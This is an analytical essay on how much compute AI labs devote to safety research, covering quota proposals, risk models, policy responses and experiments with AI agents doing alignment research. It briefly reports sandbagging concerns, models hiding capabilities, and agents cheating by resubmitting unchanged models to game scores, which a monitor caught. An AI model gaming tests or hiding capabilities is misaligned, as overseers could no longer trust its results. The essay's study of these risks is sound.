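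Auditors checking a quota would also need to read a lab's research logs, which are among its most valuable secrets. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wrote that labs were giving outside evaluators access, but not to everything employees can see, because the labs have intellectual property to protect.

### Gan's model of who gives up the compute

Chips for a safety quota have to come from either customers or capability research. Gan compares these two options in a model of a takeoff period, which runs from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, during which the lab's stock of chips doubles every six months and the lab keeps 50 percent of its chips on capability research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on serving customers.

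The monthly danger of losing control of AI is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S). Here h is the danger of running models of the current capability for a month, k is the danger of each further step in capability, speed is the number of steps per month, and S is the safety knowledge built up so far. Taking chips from research delays new models, which adds to the danger from h but gives S more time to grow, while taking chips from customers does not change when new models arrive.

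The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in a run where all the extra safety compute comes out of what customers would have used. Spread evenly over time, that compute would raise safety's share from 5 to about 15 percent. To reach 51 percent, the lab uses more of it early, when customers also lose less because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

Gan calls this a "conditional scenario" and took its two main risk judgments from the AI Futures Project's example. The 75 percent is the risk at full speed. Gan chose to read the 40 percent as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start, and used it to set how productive safety research is. To fit that reading, each month of safety work at the 5 percent share must cut all later danger by about 8 percent, which halves it in about eight months. The model's estimate of what extra compute achieves therefore rests on a guess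 about what a year's pause achieves, and if that guess is too optimistic, the 51 percent is too.

The model also assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share, so tripling the share speeds up learning by only about 36 percent. Its baseline further assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, and that safety knowledge gained on weaker models works just as well on stronger ones. The last assumption is contested, since many researchers fear that methods that work on today's models will fail on superhuman ones.

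Whether customers or research should give up compute depends on whether customers can use all the chips as soon as the takeoff ends. If they can, they lose more from a delayed end than from giving up compute during the takeoff, so the compute should come from them. If they can't, they lose little from a delay, and research should give up compute too. The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which would favour taking chips from research. But that figure includes up to 7 percent for free access to Claude. If about 6 percent of the remainder goes to safety, capability research gets about 62 percent, just under the threshold, so the accounts don't settle whether research should give up chips.

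The AI Futures Project's plan and Dean and Larsen's example both take the compute from research and leave customers with more. Gan's formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of the delay. If cutting a lab's capability share makes its research start at m times full speed, the takeoff lasts T months, where 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83/m. The table assumes that each lab's takeoff would last 18 months at full speed.

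| Plan | Capability research's share | Starting speed | Length of takeoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving research | 50% to 25% | 71% | 22 months | 4 months |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 66% to 20% | 55% | 25 months | 7 months |
| AI Futures Project's quotas, if safety work also helps capabilities | 50% to 10% | 45% | 28 months | 10 months |
| AI Futures Project's quotas, if it doesn't | 50% to 5% | 32% | 33 months | 15 months |

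Cutting capability research by 90 percent would therefore cause a delay of about 15 months, near the lower end of the one to two years Amodei had in mind. The delay is that short because the lab's chips keep doubling, so 5 percent of its compute a year from now is four times as much compute as 5 percent today. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the 10-month delay in the third row would become 22 months. A constant share also slows research most at the start, whereas the AI Futures Project wants the most time near the end, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

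### A quarter, as in nuclear power

A forum post from November 2026 also asks labs to devote 25 percent to safety, but only once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many tests. The best models that autumn scored well below 205. The 25 percent figure comes from the share of a nuclear plant's cost that goes to safety.

Nuclear plants can harm people who never agreed to the risk, and companies have built them despite having to spend heavily on safety. A quarter is therefore not obviously more than a dangerous industry can afford.

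The comparison with nuclear plants is much weaker as a reason for choosing a quarter. A plant's safety spending goes to equipment whose purpose engineers understand, such as a containment building that keeps radioactive material in if the core melts. The closest equivalent at a lab is the compute for classifiers and monitoring, which adds to the cost of every model the lab runs. Research into how reactors fail mostly doesn't appear in the cost of a particular plant, but a lab's safety share is supposed to pay for research.

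The nuclear percentage is also a result of safety rules. Regulators decide how unlikely an accident must be, and engineers design a plant that meets the standard, which determines the cost. A cheaper containment building would reduce safety's share of the cost without making the plant less safe. A quota, by contrast, sets the share without setting a level of safety. Some of the accounting problems apply to both fields, since a reactor's cooling system helps produce electricity and prevent accidents, much as RLHF makes a model both more useful and safer.

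The AI Futures Project, which also suggested a trigger based on Epoch AI's index, warned that a company could train a model to do badly on the tests that decide which rules apply. It thought auditors could probably catch this by retraining the model on the tested skills and searching the company's research records. Gan found that extra safety compute does the most good early, so waiting for a score of 205 would lose some of that benefit unless the index reaches 205 before the dangerous period starts.

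### Objections and official responses

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues accept that slowing down might become necessary but don't want quotas yet. They would first define the level at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. Past that level, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. They also want rules that don't put more cautious labs and countries at a systematic disadvantage. A national quota could create such a disadvantage if rivals abroad ignored it.

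The AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies were four to eight months behind American ones but would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of their progress comes from copying American models and methods. It expected a slowdown in the US alone to gain at most about a year. By the calculation above, its quotas would use up most or all of that lead.

Other proposals don't set a safety share. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for internal research. The post rejects taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres and six-month training pauses, at least as measures on their own. A cap on all research compute would be easier to check, because auditors wouldn't have to separate safety research from capability research. But the two would compete for compute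 under the cap, and a company under pressure could cut safety research first.

Voluntary measures are hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the pretraining run it postponed or will see when the run starts. The 14-day wait exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The post also notes that the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. Dean and Larsen's logs would address how work is classified but would not show the run's original or actual start date.

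OpenAI's Altman and Brockman answered Amodei's second essay within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. Limiting capability avoids having to decide how to divide compute, but it would need reliable tests of models that may be able to hide what they can do.

Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. No government appears to have adopted a quota on how labs divide their compute.

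Congress could try to pass such a law over Trump's objections, but overriding a veto would be difficult. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin saw better prospects for measures with support in both parties, possibly including whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports.

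The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require labs to tell the Commerce Department about catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of the duties Fist and colleagues list from the bill covers how a lab divides its compute. If the bill passed, a regulator would learn more about the dangers inside a lab but still could not tell whether the lab was meeting a compute quota.

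## Can these percentages be compared, and do they show what aligning superhuman AI would cost?

The published shares are percentages of different totals, so a reader has to convert them to one scale before comparing them. The table shows how many units of compute would go to safety under each figure at a lab with 100 units, divided roughly as Anthropic's accounts suggest: 66 for research and internal use, 27 for paying customers and 7 for free access.

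| Figure | Share of what | Units out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker's figure for Superalignment | 1 to 2% of compute | 1 to 2 |
| OpenAI's pledge as worded in 2023 | A fifth of the compute it had in 2023, set against its compute two years later | About 2 measured in electrical power, about 1 in computing power |
| Shlegeris's guess for ten worried employees | 3% of compute | 3 |
| Anthropic's reported share | 6% of research compute | 4 |
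| Altman's 2024 version of the pledge | 20% of compute | 20 |
| Bengio and colleagues' demand, applied to compute | A third of research | 22 |
| The AI Futures Project's quota | 25% of compute | 25 |
| Hinton's 2025 demand | A third of compute | 33 |

Under most changes of method, the 4 units that Anthropic reported would remain far below the 20 or more that people have promised or demanded, but the larger figures could change order. Tom's Hardware estimated that a year earlier, research and internal use took only about 51 percent of Anthropic's compute and paying customers took 44 percent. On that split, a third of research compute comes to 17 units, less than Altman's 20.

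The order changes again when measured in money, because the 2023 demand was for a third of research budgets, which include salaries. If salaries and other research costs add 50 percent to the 66 units, the budget is 99 units and a third of it is 33, well above the 25 percent quota.

Staff shares could differ even more. If safety research gets a share c of research compute, and a safety researcher uses r times as much compute as a researcher in other areas, safety researchers make up c / (c + r(1 − c)) of all researchers. When c is 6 percent, that fraction depends heavily on r, which no lab has published.

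| Compute per safety researcher, relative to other researchers | Safety's share of researchers |
|---|---|
| The same | 6% |
| Half | 11% |
| A quarter | 20% |
| A tenth | 39% |

A lab could therefore truthfully report that it devotes 6 percent of its compute and more than a third of its researchers to safety. Estimates in calendar time, such as Yudkowsky's 50 percent, can't be compared with these shares, because a lab can take longer without moving any chips to safety work.

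### Do small overheads today predict the later cost?

The measured costs are mostly small. InstructGPT's alignment runs used about 2 percent as much compute as pretraining, and Anthropic's newest classifiers add about 1 percent to the cost of serving a model. These figures would be a good guide to future costs if the cost of alignment rose smoothly as models grew.

Some recent evidence suggests that it might even shrink. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, using only training data that Sonnet wrote. In about 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one scored 65 percent on an automated audit, in which an AI puts the model in situations that might tempt it to misbehave. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's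 full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet's solution used about 2,400 training examples, while Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons to align its Llama 2 chat model.

The early version had already received some training on alignment data, so Anthropic had paid part of the cost before Sonnet started. The audit covered ten kinds of failure that researchers already knew how to test for, such as deception and flattery. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement lasts through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, when new bad behavior could develop. Opus was only 2 points ahead of Sonnet on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model far more capable than its supervisors.

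In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to expect a jump. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may reasonably disagree, and worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Capability research is mostly crisp, because a developer can train a model, test it and adjust. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or deliberately misaligned small models, and then must judge how much the results reveal about how the powerful model would behave.

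Bad judgement of this kind is common in science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. They could still correct their mistake when they discovered it, but with a misaligned superhuman system, people might discover the mistake only after release, when it is too late to correct it.

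Extra spending also buys less assurance when safety tests share the same mistakes. Suppose a lab runs five tests, each with a 20 percent chance of passing a misaligned model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03 percent. If they all rest on the same wrong assumption, the chance is still 20 percent, so the four extra tests add no assurance. Bowkis and colleagues think using AI systems as researchers would make this worse, because copies of the same model share training data and tend to make the same errors. Those errors would also mostly be the ones people are least likely to catch, since developers train the models to produce work that people approve of.

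The cost could also jump while people can still judge an AI's answers, because some failures may take much more computing to detect. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods on each failure because each attempt took around half an hour on one chip, for a total of about 75 chip-hours per failure. The researchers expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, and then only occasionally. If seeing such a failure reliably took 100 two-day runs per method, each on one chip, testing 150 methods would take 720,000 chip-hours, nearly 10,000 times as many.

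Today's overheads are therefore a fair guide to the cost of aligning the next model if it fails in ways that people can already describe and cheaply test, but they are close to useless for a model that fails in other ways.

### Does a low share mean a low cost?

Low safety spending by labs doesn't imply that safety is cheap, as a simple model shows. Suppose the expected loss from misaligned AI (its probability multiplied by the damage) is $100 billion, and every extra billion spent on safety cuts the remaining loss by the same proportion. Spending $z billion then leaves a loss of $100e^(−kz) billion, where k measures how effective the spending is. The total of spending and remaining loss is smallest when z = ln(100k) / k, or when z = 0 if k is 0.01 or less.

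| k | Cut in the remaining loss from each $1 billion | Best amount to spend | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | Nothing | $100 billion |
| 0.02 | 2% | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 0.1 | 10% | $23 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | 63% | $5 billion | $1 billion |

It makes sense to spend little on alignment both when it is easy and when it is nearly hopeless, so readers can't tell from low spending alone which case applies.

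A company also has reason to spend less than society would want, because it bears only part of the loss. If a lab would suffer a twentieth of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 billion. With k at 0.1, the lab's optimal spending in the model is then zero, while society would want it to spend $23 billion. Anthropic's legal form is meant to narrow this gap. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and the responsible development of AI, but that duty doesn't set an amount to spend.

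Anthropic's finances suggest that it could spend more on safety. In his review of the prospectus, Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion, hundreds of times the roughly $0.36 billion that its safety compute may have cost in the first half of 2026. Not all of that cash is free, because Anthropic has signed contracts for about $800 billion of compute. Chips are also scarcer than money for now. But Anthropic seems to hold back mainly because of competition. According to Mowshowitz, it won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. The company also expects the numbers it published in September to change if labs coordinate, so they probably don't reflect only what the work requires.

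### Does a high demand mean a high cost?

A figure based on need should change when evidence about the need changes. The demand for a third has not changed since 2023, although models, methods and the price of some safeguards have changed greatly. The base changed when Hinton asked for a third of compute instead of a third of research budgets, which raised the request for the example lab from 22 to 33 units. The AI Futures Project would start its safety floor at 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent once the rules worked, so its figure depends on how well regulators can enforce it.

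These look like bargaining positions, or at least like numbers chosen to be easy to ask for. That doesn't make them too high. The stakes are so large that critics can have good reasons to demand a lot without knowing the cost. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a government that cared equally about everyone would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk of an AI catastrophe, even if that risk were about 1 percent, the bottom of the range among AI experts. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of the world economy.

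The calculation estimates that people would give up 10 percent of their consumption every year to live in a world where a good outcome from AI is guaranteed instead of one where AI is risky. No lab or government can buy that guarantee, and spending a tenth of consumption would be worth much less if it removed only half the risk, or none. The result also assumes that AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, which makes the future that people would be protecting very rich. It supports spending far more than the world does now, but the 10 percent is an estimate of what safety would be worth. Achieving safety could cost a thousandth of that or be impossible at any price.

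In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, a company's spending on computer security should never exceed 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the loss it expects from a breach, and should often be far less. This well-known limit is close to a third, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to controls on AI agents. The simple model above has the same ceiling. Its best spending peaks at $37 billion, when k is about 0.027.

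The 37 percent ceiling is a share of the expected loss, not of anyone's budget, so it does not support the 2023 demand. A 1 percent chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $1 trillion, which would put the ceiling at about $370 billion, roughly 40 times Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first half of 2026. For a risk of this size, almost any amount a lab could spend would be below the ceiling.

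### What has extra safety compute bought?

Turning a share into a cost requires knowing k, the amount of risk that a unit of safety spending removes. The closest thing to a measurement of k comes from experiments in which AI agents do alignment research, because researchers have reported both their cost and their results.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000 in compute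 and model use, or $22 an hour.

Two people working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid, would cost $16,800 before any compute. So the two efforts cost about the same, and the agents closed four times as much of the gap. That comparison applies to the test the research was built for. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the idea badly, and think richer methods might work.

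Chen and colleagues' main experiments used a newer model and a wider set of problems. For each of the ten failures, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, each using about $4 of model time an hour, for a total of at most $960 plus about 75 chip-hours for training. The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea, or $1,200 at their hourly rate. The people proposed ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The gains held on a test the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The winning methods also passed checks on mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, so the performance tax was small on the abilities tested.

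The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and picking the best of about 150 noisy scores pushes the winner's score up. About 2.4 percent of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by luck. A monitor caught these, but it added to the cost of the work, and the agents didn't try hard to hide their cheating.

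The experiments help explain why OpenAI's Superalignment team could be short of compute while DeepMind's team was short of people. When a problem has a reliable score, a lab can now buy research by the hour, and the supply of chips limits the pace. Chen and colleagues found that giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference. Without a reliable score, more chips only produce more work for people to check. Wen and colleagues also named people as the limit, but expected the bottleneck to move from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good tests.

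Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic estimates AI at least collaborates in more than 90 percent of the company's AI research and development. If so, the supply of compute may soon matter more for fixing known failures than it did in 2024. But doubling the example lab's safety compute from 4 units to 8 would mostly produce more fixes for known problems. Somebody still has to find the unknown ones, and the share of that work that needs no extra compute may be higher than the half Gan assumes for safety learning.

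Even good results on these tests show only how much of a gap on a test each dollar closed. They don't give a value for k, because nobody has worked out how much closing the gap lowers the chance of catastrophe. According to Bowkis and colleagues, that conversion is one of the judgements people are likely to get wrong.

### Can anyone price a method that doesn't exist?

If k were known and constant, cutting a risk from p to a target q would cost ln(p/q) / k billion dollars. Going from a 50 percent risk to 5 percent would cost about $115 billion if k were 0.02 per billion dollars, $23 billion if it were 0.1 and $2.3 billion if it were 1. Lowering the target from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would only double the cost, whereas being wrong about k could multiply it by 50.

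The case against stating any price is that k may not stay constant. Known methods may reduce the risk only to some floor. If they all depend on people recognising good behaviour, and people cannot do this for superhuman systems, the floor might be 10 percent, and no amount of money spent on those methods would reduce it to 5 percent. The money would then have to go towards finding a new method. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, treated a permanent solution as something that humanity might or might not be able to afford, but the cost of a discovery that nobody has made cannot be added up in advance. Bowkis and colleagues count finding no solution among the ways an automated programme could fail, though in that case the researchers would know that they had failed.

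The reply is that people plan under this kind of uncertainty all the time, and that labs still choose a price when they decline to name one. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic links its recent growth in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A lab that wants enough compute for safety in 2028 therefore has to decide in 2026 or 2027 roughly how much to order. It can postpone part of the decision if it can move chips between teams, as Anthropic can because it runs its compute as a single pool. People who can design tests take longer to find and train, and a lab can't order them in advance as it does chips.

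Rough prices also help a lab choose between projects. If a lab knows that a decent fix for a well-defined failure costs a few thousand dollars, it should probably pay for the fix and put its senior researchers on something else. If spending ten times as much brings no improvement on a test the agents haven't seen, the lab has learned that it is near the limit of what more money can achieve, which is more useful than another fix. These prices need constant revision, but planners can use them even if they are off by more than a factor of two.

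The reply is convincing for next year's budget, but it doesn't show whether a given share is enough. That depends on the minimum that alignment requires, and the experiments behind the cost estimates all used problems where success was easy to see. A lab that spends 25 percent of its compute on safety is more likely to find that minimum than one that spends 4 percent, provided it uses the compute to look for it.
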